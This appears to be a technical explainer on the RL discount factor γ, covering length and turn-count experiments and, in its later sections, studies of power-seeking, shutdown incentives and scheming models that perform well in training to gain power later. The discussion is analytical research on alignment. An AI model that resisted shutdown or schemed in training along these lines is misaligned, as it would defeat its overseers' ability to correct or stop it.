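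GRPO can also train agents if the designer treats the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues object that this fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to solve a task quickly. A designer can restore the incentive by multiplying each final score by γᵀ, where T is the number of turns, before comparing scores within the group. Even then, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit.

When a discount is part of the score, dividing by the standard deviation makes even a very mild discount push strongly towards shorter answers on questions that the model always answers correctly. Suppose a group contains three correct answers of 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. At γ = 0.9999 their scores are 0.923, 0.905 and 0.887, and their advantages are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. At γ = 0.99999 the scores differ by only a tenth as much, but the division cancels this and the advantages are almost the same.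 γ matters mainly in groups that mix correct and wrong answers, where it determines how much length counts compared with correctness.

### Shorter answers at matched accuracy

To test their proof that a γ close enough to 1 favours short answers without sacrificing accuracy, Ayoub and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and scored each answer as

γᴷ × correctness + formatting reward

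where correctness is 1 or 0 and K is the number of reasoning tokens. The tokens of the final answer don't count towards K. When the researchers discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Four openly available models were trained with GRPO, with and without the discount. Accuracy is the percentage of problems a model solved with its first answer, and length is the average number of tokens.

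| Test | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
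| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Olympiad | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The gains of about ten points on AMC 2023 amount to about four more correct answers, because that test has only 40 problems.

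The way the researchers chose γ explains part of this success. They trained with several discounts, kept those that didn't lower training accuracy, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The table therefore shows that each model had a harmless discount, which is weaker than showing that discounts are generally harmless. The researchers don't list the values they selected, so others would have to repeat the search. In a separate test with the small Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

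Training can also go wrong before it reaches the best policy for a given γ. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model can learn to stop early and forget how to reason if it changes too quickly. They therefore penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, and replaced that copy at regular intervals. Where necessary, they also had the discounted model write more answers per question, to make up for the training data lost to shorter answers.

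Most of these answers were under 1,000 tokens, so a γ that suits them could be much too low for a 10,000-token answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it writes 10,000 tokens and less often when it writes 5,000. At γ = 0.9999, the shorter answers have a higher expected discounted return as long as they are right more than 55% of the time. At γ = 0.99999, that threshold rises to 86%.

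The same calculation applies to turns. If an agent succeeds in 90% of its 20-turn attempts, then at γ = 0.95 the objective favours a 15-turn approach that succeeds more than 70% of the time. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is again 86%.

### A low discount on correctness

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested discounts that were clearly too low for the length of the answers. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to imitate long solutions, and let it write up to 14,336 tokens per answer. They trained it using PPO with two kinds of reward, one based on the answer's correctness and length, and the other a small penalty on tokens in repeated passages.

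Repetition is a local fault, while an early idea can determine whether an answer thousands of tokens later is correct. The researchers therefore gave each reward its own discount in the advantage formula. With λ = 1, the advantage was the sum of the two discounted returns minus the value estimate. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent.

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
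|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

A discount of 0.999 on the repetition penalty gave the best result on three of the four tests. Any discount on the correctness reward hurt performance. At γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 tokens, the trained model did worse on every test than it had before reinforcement learning.

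Lowering the discount factor for the correctness reward also made the model switch between approaches more often, which Yeo and colleagues measured by counting the word "alternatively". In one example at γ = 0.99, the model considers one approach to an equation, drops it for another after a sentence or two, and then looks for a third. They suggest that only the tokens shortly before the answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the intermediate steps. The word count is a rough measure of abandoned approaches, but the fall in accuracy fits this explanation.

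These results are consistent with those of Ayoub and colleagues. When a GRPO score includes γᴷ, all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the early tokens still get credit when the answer is correct. In the PPO experiment, each token has its own return, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 2,000 tokens away has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The discount therefore encouraged brevity but also left most of the reasoning tokens with almost no credit for the result.

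### Fewer turns in a guessing game

A preference for speed is useful when the designer wants to teach the model to solve a task quickly. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which means guessing the middle of the remaining range each time.

With γ = 1 and enough turns, a model that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on gets the same reward for finding the number as one that searches efficiently. In the experiment, lower values of γ led to fewer turns, and the model approached the optimum given by Liu and colleagues, log₂ 50 or about 5.6 turns. Perfect binary search in fact averages 4.9 guesses, because some guesses are right early, and never takes more than six.

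They used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that gives each turn its own discounted return, and normalized the returns across each training batch. According to Liu and colleagues, designers who use GRPO have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a similar discount for a research agent trained mainly with REINFORCE. If an attempt with T steps is correct and earns reward r, step i receives r × γ^(T−i). The discount applies only to correct attempts, so it does not encourage the agent to prolong failed ones.

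### Lost accuracy on longer tasks

In the guessing game, using fewer turns does not reduce the chance of success. But many practical tasks require a certain number of turns, and in those tasks a discount can teach an agent to skip necessary work. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent might have to move a wake-up alarm and switch off all the others. Automatic checks test whether each part of the task is complete.

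Their method runs these checks after every turn. A turn's reward is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and a fully completed task earns an extra reward of 1 at the end. The advantage has two parts. The first compares each attempt's total score with those of other attempts at the same task. The second compares the return from each turn onwards with the average over all turns in the group, and only this part uses γ.

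If an agent adds a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later. At γ = 0.95, those rewards then count 5% less toward the returns of earlier turns, even if the extra turn was a useful check. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax.

With discounting, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 94.1%, 94.2% and 91.9% of the groups where all attempts succeeded, for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters respectively. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1 reduced these shares to 5.0%, 6.3% and 15.5%.

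Agents trained at γ = 0.95 completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% of the test tasks at the three model sizes, while those trained at γ = 1 completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7%. The difference for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between training runs, but the differences for the other two are much clearer. The next table divides the tasks by how often a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved them.

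| Model | γ | Easy: turns | Easy: success | Medium: turns | Medium: success | Hard: turns | Hard: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1 | 18.4 | 93.3% | 23.9 | 73.8% | 33.7 | 20.2% |
| 4 billion | 0.95 | 15.5 | 92.6% | 20.2 | 69.0% | 29.3 | 17.9% |
| 9 billion | 1 | 16.4 | 95.2% | 21.5 | 78.7% | 31.2 | 19.4% |
| 9 billion | 0.95 | 14.0 | 88.6% | 18.0 | 64.8% | 24.1 | 9.8% |

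Ma and colleagues conclude that the discount removed turns that medium and hard tasks needed. Their results support this, although the 9-billion-parameter model also lost 6.6 points on easy tasks. At γ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.21 at the first turn of a 31-turn attempt, compared with 0.46 in a 16-turn attempt. The pressure to finish early is therefore strongest on the tasks that need the most turns.

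Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeds, since the agent can already do those tasks. The smallest model did about as well as without a discount, but the other two completed only 73.6% and 74.3% of the tasks, over four points less than at γ = 1. The habit of finishing quickly probably carried over to tasks where it did harm.

Ma and colleagues tested only γ = 0.95 and γ = 1, so a milder discount might have saved turns with little loss in performance. At γ = 0.99, an extra turn reduces the value of later rewards by 1% instead of 5%. Their results are still a good reason not to copy 0.95 from another system. GiGPO, another method for training agents, uses 0.95 by default, and when they changed it to 1, the completion rate of their largest model rose from 57.0% to 74.4%.

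### Short horizons with a score at every turn

Much lower discounts can work if the designer can score what each turn produces. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes programs for graphics processors and improves them over several turns, with each version scored for correctness and speed. If a turn earned only its own score, the model would get no credit for a poor first version that led to a good later one. Giving every turn the best score of the whole attempt would ignore what each turn contributed.

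The researchers rewarded each turn with a discounted combination of its own score and later scores. Adding the scores with γ = 0.4 produced the most improvement over eight turns, although the first version was worse than with other settings. This γ gives a horizon of 1.7 turns, and a score three turns later has a weight of 0.064. With fewer turns, γ = 0.8 worked better when the researchers took the highest discounted score instead of the sum.

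*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) also discounts rewards turn by turn and reports that the right γ is crucial to successful training. These results don't transfer to a task with one reward at the end. At γ = 0.4, a reward at the end of 20 turns would have a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the first turn's return.

### Discount or length penalty

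A more direct way to shorten answers is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small per-token penalty as equivalent to discounting when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The two are similar on questions the model usually solves but differ on questions it usually fails.

If a model always solves a question in 10,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.00001 per token and a discount of γ = 0.99999 per token both reduce the value of its answer from 1 to about 0.9. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the penalty makes the attempt worth 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09, so the model would do better to give a wrong answer immediately. With the discount, the attempt is worth about 0.009, which is still more than the 0 it would get for an immediate wrong answer.

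*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty can teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem, and that a single value rarely suits questions that need answers of different lengths. The paper describes discounting as safer but notes that it can reduce accuracy when the necessary reasoning is longer than the effective horizon. It recommends using λ in PPO instead.

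Other penalties avoid some of these problems. Yeo and colleagues gave correct answers rewards ranging from +2 for the shortest to +1 for the longest, and wrong answers rewards ranging from −10 for the shortest to 0 for the longest. This encourages the model to keep working when it is likely to be wrong. But with enough training, the model began repeating itself to lengthen its answers to hard questions, so the researchers added the repetition penalty.

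Yang and colleagues describe several methods that aim for a particular answer length. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers above a limit and lowers the limit during training. DAPO penalizes only answers above a threshold, and the penalty grows the further they exceed it. LCPO states a length budget in the prompt and trains the model to follow it. LEASH strengthens its penalty when answers are too long and relaxes it when they are short.

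### How to choose

1. Train at γ = 1 first, with no length penalty, and record accuracy and length separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. Length may fall without any special incentive. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, further training on just eight problems cut a small model's average answer from 6,848 tokens to 3,119. Its accuracy fell by one to three points on three mathematics tests but rose by more than 12 points on a general science test.

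2. If the remaining length is acceptable, use neither a discount nor a penalty. This is also the best default for agents whose tasks vary widely in the number of turns they need.

3. If there is a fixed limit on cost or response time, use an explicit penalty that starts near that limit. Shorter answers are then unaffected, so the model can use the full allowance on hard questions.

4. If shorter is better at any length, try a discount on the correctness reward. To choose a starting value, decide how much success may fall in exchange for a given saving. If a 1% relative loss is acceptable for saving 1,000 tokens, γ is 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.99999 per token. If it is acceptable for saving five turns, γ is 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998 per turn. For the 10,000-token answer and the 20-turn task, these values give the final reward weights of 0.90 and 0.96 at the first step.

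5. Give wrong answers 0, leave formatting rewards undiscounted, and use a separate, lower γ for local faults such as repetition.

6. Adjust γ by repeatedly halving the range between a value that preserves accuracy and one that reduces it, as Ayoub and colleagues suggest. Use several training runs and new tasks for the comparison, and reject any value that lowers success on hard tasks, even if the average stays the same. Repeat the search for a larger model, since the damage in AppWorld grew with model size.

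Any single γ is a compromise when users want quick answers to some questions and thorough ones to others. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that wrote up to 13 solutions to "2+3" before answering. It proposes training one model with several discounts, each linked to an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible" or "Take as much time as needed", so that the user could choose the horizon.

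## Which later consequences a discounted objective gives up

The discount factor γ also sets how much a later harm counts against a present gain. With γ below 1, a small gain now can outweigh a much larger loss that comes late enough, and a loss after the end of the episode has no weight. These are properties of the objective, and a trained agent may or may not neglect the same consequences.

### The exchange rate between now and later

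A gain g now outweighs a loss L that comes k steps later when

g > γᵏL

At γ = 0.9997, discounting reduces a loss 20,000 steps away to just under 0.0025 of its size, so an immediate gain of 0.0025 outweighs a loss of 1 at that distance. At OpenAI Five's speed, 20,000 steps take about 45 minutes.

Solving for k gives the delay at which the two balance, which is close to ln(L/g) times the effective horizon:

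| Size of the loss relative to the gain | Delay in effective horizons | Delay at γ = 0.99 | Delay at γ = 0.9997, OpenAI Five's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 229 steps | 17 min |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 458 steps | 34 min |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 687 steps | 51 min |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 1,375 steps | 1.7 hours |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the loss. A loss a thousand times larger, as in the fourth row compared with the third, needs to come only 51 minutes later for the same small gain to outweigh it. For an uncertain loss, L is the loss times its probability.

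Discounting also rewards an agent for postponing a harm. At γ = 0.9997, delaying a harm by one half-life, about five minutes, is worth as much as halving it, so an agent that is losing has an incentive to prolong the game.

Harms that grow quickly enough are an exception. If a harm doubles in less time than its discount weight takes to halve, its weighted size increases the longer it continues.

### Losses that continue forever

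A loss of c on every step from step k onwards has a total weight of

γᵏc/(1−γ)

For c = 1, γ = 0.9997 and k = 20,000, the discounted loss is about 8.3. A single gain of 8.3 now therefore outweighs a loss of 1 on every step starting 20,000 steps from now, although the undiscounted loss grows without limit. If the loss starts immediately, a single gain of 3,334 still outweighs it. Under an average-reward objective, a permanent loss would outweigh any single gain.

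The discounted objective also favours a policy that earns an extra 0.0025 per step forever, starting now, but loses 1 per step from step 20,000 on. This policy is worse on every step from that point.

The objective also penalizes a permanent loss only slightly more than a long one. The first five effective horizons account for 99.3% of the total weight of a constant, permanent loss. At γ = 0.9997 and OpenAI Five's speed, five horizons last 37 minutes, so a loss of that length counts almost as much as one that starts at the same time and never stops.

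### Losses after the end of the episode

For an episode that ends at step T, Murphy defines the return as zero from step T on. Harm that occurs later does not affect the return even at γ = 1, so the end of the episode limits which consequences count, separately from the discount.

Suppose a language model is trained at γ = 1 to write programs, and an episode ends when the program passes its tests. If the program deletes a user's files a week later, the objective does not include that harm at any value of γ. The designer would have to lengthen the episode or add a test that detects the fault.

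In other tasks, only the discount determines how much later consequences count. For example, a controller that runs a factory continuously has no final step. If it makes one decision a minute at γ = 0.99, a machine failure a day later has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A higher γ would help by giving that failure more weight.

Over a long episode, the main limit on which later consequences count shifts from the discount to the end of the episode. With m steps left, the episode's end removes a share γᵐ of the total weight that an endless task would place on future rewards. In a 20,000-step game at γ = 0.9997, this share is 0.25% at the first move, 37% with about 3,300 steps (7.4 minutes) left, and 97% with 100 steps left.

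A designer can use the boundary deliberately. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes BoMAI, an agent that works in a closed room and chooses actions only for the reward of the current episode, which ends by the time the door opens. Any power the agent gained outside the room would come too late to change that reward, so a plan to gain it has no value under the objective.

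An objective can include rewards beyond the point where the environment resets. Designers often stop a task after a fixed number of steps to collect more varied data. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends bootstrapping at such a cut-off, so that rewards that would have come later still count. Code that treats the cut-off as a real ending gives those rewards no weight. OpenAI Five bootstrapped at the end of each 256-step piece, so its objective was not limited to the 34 seconds that a piece covered.

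*Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the period over which training actively punishes a model for not optimizing. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything that happens later.

Later consequences can still count indirectly if the reward depends on a forecast of them. In an example from *Scheming AIs*, a company immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. The objective then includes the company's forecast of that profit, so a later harm the company fails to foresee still has no weight.

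### The factor that most code leaves out

The calculations above count delay from the moment of a decision. The standard discounted objective counts it from the start of the episode, so the two agree only for the first decision. The gradient of that objective, the direction in which a small change of the policy increases it fastest, is the average over episodes of

u₀Q₀ + γu₁Q₁ + γ²u₂Q₂ + …

Here uₜ is the direction that makes the action taken at step t more likely, and Qₜ is the expected discounted return from that action on. The discount appears both inside Qₜ, where it gives less weight to rewards that come longer after the action, and in the outer factor γᵗ, which gives less weight to actions taken later in the episode.

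Most policy gradient code drops the outer factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. None of them applied the factor explicitly, and only one of the eight original papers mentioned leaving it out. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for omitting it.

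Common code also omits the outer factor for a practical reason. At γ = 0.9997, that factor would give a decision at step 18,000 a weight of 0.0045, so the agent would learn very little about the end of a long game. Without it, every decision counts equally. A loss at step 19,000 has a weight of only 0.003 when measured from the start of the game, but 0.74 when measured from a decision made 1,000 steps earlier. Common code therefore discounts an effect by how long after its cause it comes, not by how late it comes in the episode.

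Nota and Thomas prove that this update is a weighted sum of the gradients of the values of all visited states, with weight 1 for the starting state and 1−γ for each later one. At γ = 0.9, the action at step 2 gets a weight of 0.81 through the starting state's value, 0.09 through the value of the state at step 1, and 0.1 through the value of the state at step 2, for a total of 1. The update therefore treats each later state partly as a new starting state, with a full horizon ahead.

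However, the update leaves out how the policy affects which of these fresh starts occur, so in general it is not the gradient of any function. For example, in a two-step game from the paper, the agent earns 1 only if it chooses correctly twice, and a wrong first choice ends the game. Let p and q be its chances of choosing correctly at the first and second steps. The common update corresponds to a slope of γq with respect to p and a slope of p with respect to q.

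If these were the slopes of some function, its total increase from p = q = 0 to p = q = 1 would be the same whichever variable was raised first. But raising p first and then q gives an increase of 0 + 1 = 1, while raising q first and then p gives 0 + γ = γ. These are equal only when γ = 1, so no such function exists for any lower γ.

An update that does not follow a gradient can lead to a very bad policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the agent has to use the same probabilities in every state. Always choosing action A earns +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing B earns −1, +2 and −100. By the third step, the second choice has already determined the final reward, so at γ = 0 no decision gets credit for it. A is better by 2 at the first step and worse by 4 at the second, so the update moves towards B. Always choosing B is the worst policy for both the undiscounted total and the discounted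 objective, which at γ = 0 counts only the first reward. Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist in long tasks with γ at 0.99 or higher.

The proof covers only updates that use exact values and data from the current policy. It does not rule out that PPO follows the gradient of a temporary objective for each fixed batch of data. In some tasks, such as one-step tasks, the update is a true gradient at any γ. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the update differs from the undiscounted gradient by at most an amount proportional to 1−γ. Nota and Thomas accept that methods without the outer factor work well in practice and say that the reason is still unknown. For such methods, the exchange rate describes how each decision gets credit, but not a single overall quantity that training maximizes.

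### How the value of keeping options open depends on γ

Some later consequences matter for many different goals. An agent that is switched off, for example, usually can't earn further reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied how often it is best to keep options open in tasks with finitely many states. They compared all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to those states. In their terms, one action tends to be optimal over another if it is the better choice under at least as many of these assignments as the other is.

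One result from Turner and colleagues holds for every γ from 0 to 1. If the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of the possible futures after another, the action with more futures tends to be optimal. The copy has to match step by step, and they call this symmetry hard to satisfy. At γ = 0 the result can amount to a tie between the two actions, because only the next reward matters.

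Their result about shutdown applies to many more environments, but only when the agent maximizes average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Average reward depends on the states or cycles in which an agent can remain forever, not on how long the agent takes to reach them. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. If the agent can also settle in several other states, most reward functions give at least one of them a higher average reward than shutdown.

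A simple example shows why this result may not hold at a lower γ. An agent can shut down immediately or travel for d extra steps, without reward, to one of three places where it can stay forever. The four final states, including shutdown, give rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 per step in some order.

| Weight after the extra steps, γᵈ | Extra steps at γ = 0.9997 | Share of orders in which shutdown is best |
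|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | up to 743 | 25% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 744 to 1,702 | 50% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,703 to 3,053 | 75% |
| below 0.4 | 3,054 or more | 100% |

Turner and colleagues measure power as the average value an agent can achieve across different rewards, adjusted so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. This measure changes continuously with γ, so an action that gains strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether an action that is optimal at γ = 1 is also optimal when γ is close enough to 1. They conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

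Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting reassigned rewards reveals little about any particular agent, because designers do not choose rewards at random. Suppose they replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most reward assignments favour entering Dreamland. If the argument predicts behaviour, designers can easily remove the danger by adding Dreamland. But if a capable agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

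Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reply in more detail, counting only rewards under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The rewards of states the agent never visited can still be swapped freely. In a new situation where the agent can reach only unvisited states, at least n times as many reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it.

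The number n counts the reachable states to which the agent can keep returning and whose discounted number of visits exceeds 1. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once in this setting, so swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of these states can make that state the better choice. As γ increases, n grows because more distant alternatives to shutdown qualify. A state where the agent can stay forever qualifies if it is at most about 460 steps away at γ = 0.99, or about 27,000 steps away at γ = 0.9997.

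Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the argument assumes the agent is equally likely to learn any of these rewards, although experience with similar situations should make some much more likely than others. This is a serious gap in the prediction, but it does not affect the count. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this often predicts little unless an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power.

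### Paying now to influence shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley connects patience with shutdown without counting rewards. A patient agent here is one that accepts a loss now for a large enough gain later. Thornley proves that in each case where an agent is patient, it is also willing to give something up earlier, either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one.

The theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences are transitive, and that they do not depend on what else is available. It also assumes that its preferences depend only on how well it does at each step and when someone presses the shutdown button.

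To prove this, suppose the agent would rather continue than be shut down at some later step. Because it is patient, it would like even better to lose a little now and gain more at that later step. By transitivity, it prefers this third outcome to being shut down without the earlier loss. If the agent would rather be shut down, the same reasoning shows that it would accept an earlier loss to cause the shutdown.

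In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts would rather find 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. It is therefore willing to give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown at the second step that would prevent it from finding the 101. If the agent maximizes a discounted sum of facts, it has this preference whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495.

The higher γ is, the more immediate reward an agent would give up to prevent a later shutdown. If the agent earns 1 per step and would otherwise continue forever, preventing a shutdown k steps from now is worth γᵏ/(1−γ) in immediate reward. For a shutdown 100 steps away, this is 37 at γ = 0.99 and 3,235 at γ = 0.9997. For a shutdown 1,000 steps away, it is 0.004 at γ = 0.99 and 2,469 at γ = 0.9997. If the episode would end m steps after the shutdown anyway, preventing the shutdown is worth at most m, whatever γ is.

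Thornley considers training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward and calls the approach promising. However, less patient agents are generally less useful, and the approach works only if the agent always loses more than it gains by interfering with shutdown.

The main objection, from Thorstad, is that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and that it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a further reason to comply. Thorstad was objecting to another theorem in Thornley's paper, which assumes that the agent does not mind having tried to manipulate the button. The patience theorem does not assume this, but an agent that minds ignoring a request would still violate that theorem's assumptions, unless obedience is part of how well the agent does at each step.

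Thornley objects to a similar proposal, training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button. The learned aversion might cover only the methods that appeared in training, such as blocking access to the button, but not others, such as misleading the person who would press it. It might also be too weak, because a patient agent can accept doing something it dislikes for the sake of later reward.

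With a discounted objective, designers can calculate how large the penalty for interfering with a shutdown has to be. If the agent earns at most 1 per step, preventing a shutdown is never worth more than the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, a penalty above 100 is therefore always enough, provided that it is applied at the moment of interference and covers every way of interfering. At γ = 0.9997, the same guarantee requires a penalty above 3,333, so raising γ can make a previously sufficient penalty too small.

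## Which later consequences a trained agent comes to pursue

A discounted objective gives very little weight to a loss many horizons away, and none to a loss after the episode ends. The trained agent may still give weight to such losses. Training selects a policy by the rewards it earns in training episodes, and two policies that earn the same rewards in those episodes can treat later consequences differently in other situations.

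An agent can also affect the distant future without pursuing it. At γ = 0.99, it is worth giving up 5 units of reward to build a machine that then earns 1 per step, because the early rewards alone outweigh the 5, yet the machine may run for a million steps. Lasting effects alone are therefore weak evidence of what an agent pursues. Better evidence is whether it would give up reward to bring about effects that its training objective leaves out.

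### The case that concern stops at the horizon

Training penalizes sacrifices for anything far beyond the horizon. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 1,000 units a thousand steps later. At γ = 0.99, the discounted gain is only 0.043, so the sacrifice lowers the return by 0.957, and a policy gradient method makes it less likely. If the gain comes after the episode ends, the sacrifice lowers the return by the full 1 at any γ.

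Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If the model spent that time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would lose reward for not solving the problem itself, even if the letter made an eventual solution more likely. Designers can also deliberately train a model not to pursue later consequences. For example, they can offer a model that collects gold coins a choice between coins in the current episode and more coins later, and train it not to choose the later ones.

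The argument is strictly true only for a hard limit, such as the end of an episode. If the payment in the first example brought 100,000 instead of 1,000, the gain would be worth 4.3 after discounting, and training would favour paying.

The sacrifice also has to occur in training and reduce reward enough for the learner to detect. Suppose a habit lowers the expected result by 0.01 in an evenly matched game scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the learner needs about 80,000 games with the habit and 80,000 without it. *Scheming AIs* calls this kind of tolerance "slack", and it lets a model keep a goal that gets slightly less than the maximum reward.

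### How a longer-term goal could survive training

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce agents that want reward for its own sake. Reward changes the network's parameters in ways that strengthen the computations that led to it. The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward over the pizza.

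If Turner is right, γ need not appear in the agent's goals either. It changes how strongly each later reward affects the parameters, but the trained agent might like pizza without caring when it gets it. Turner limits this claim to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn a policy without a model of the environment. Even with these methods, a network could learn an internal procedure that predicts reward and pursues it, so the training method does not determine what the agent wants.

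An agent can come to care about consequences beyond its horizon by valuing intermediate states. For example, a robot that delivers parcels in one-hour episodes might learn to recharge when its battery is low. If it can't see a clock, it may also recharge in the last few minutes, when the charge will help only whoever uses the robot next. It then behaves as if a full battery were valuable in itself. If it can see a clock, it can learn to spend those minutes on deliveries instead, so training should discourage late recharging.

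Some evidence suggests that language models treat intermediate states as means rather than ends. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues compared models' ratings of such states with the ratings expected if only the states' likely consequences mattered. The match was closer in larger models and disappeared when the researchers made the links between states unrealistic. An agent that values resources only as means should lose interest in them once they can no longer serve its goal. However, the models were rating described outcomes, and an agent's habits could differ from its ratings.

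Training can also leave a model with a goal that has no time limit. "Collect gold coins" and "collect gold coins in this episode" produce the same behaviour if no training episode lets the model give up coins now for more coins after the episode ends. *Scheming AIs* suggests that the unlimited version may be the default, because a time limit is an extra restriction the model has to learn. A model might also measure time in tokens, clicks or simulated steps, and a habit of finishing within 100 clicks does not determine whether the model pursues outcomes a year away.

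Designers often want an agent to care about what happens after the episode ends. A company may train a chatbot on short conversations, yet want it to refuse to help build a bomb that would go off in ten years. The company can teach this by rewarding answers that seem safe in the long run, but it can't distinguish all the long-term goals that would lead to such answers.

The main reply to these arguments is adversarial training, such as giving a model a choice between coins now and coins later. It works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this might take the coins now to keep training from changing its goals. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a plan requires a goal that extends beyond the episode.

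Carlsmith's gut estimate is a chance of about 25% that a model will scheme substantially if it is somewhat more capable than people, pursues coherent goals, understands its situation and has had standard training on varied long tasks. Carlsmith also suggests that shorter training tasks could lower the risk. A month-long episode doesn't directly push a model to care about the following year, but it gives the model practice in predicting and planning for late consequences. This is plausible, but it is Carlsmith's intuition rather than an experimental result.

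### Selection outside the main learning loop

The period that designers call an episode may be shorter than the period over which training rewards results. *Scheming AIs* calls the first the intuitive episode and the second the incentivized episode. For example, during pretraining, a language model predicts one token at a time, but training also shapes its internal computations to help predict later tokens. Treating each prediction as a separate episode would therefore underestimate the horizon.

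Selecting among agents after training can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Suppose designers train 1,000 StarCraft agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favours any agent that sacrifices earlier games to improve its last one, if the game allows that, even though the learning algorithm treats each game separately.

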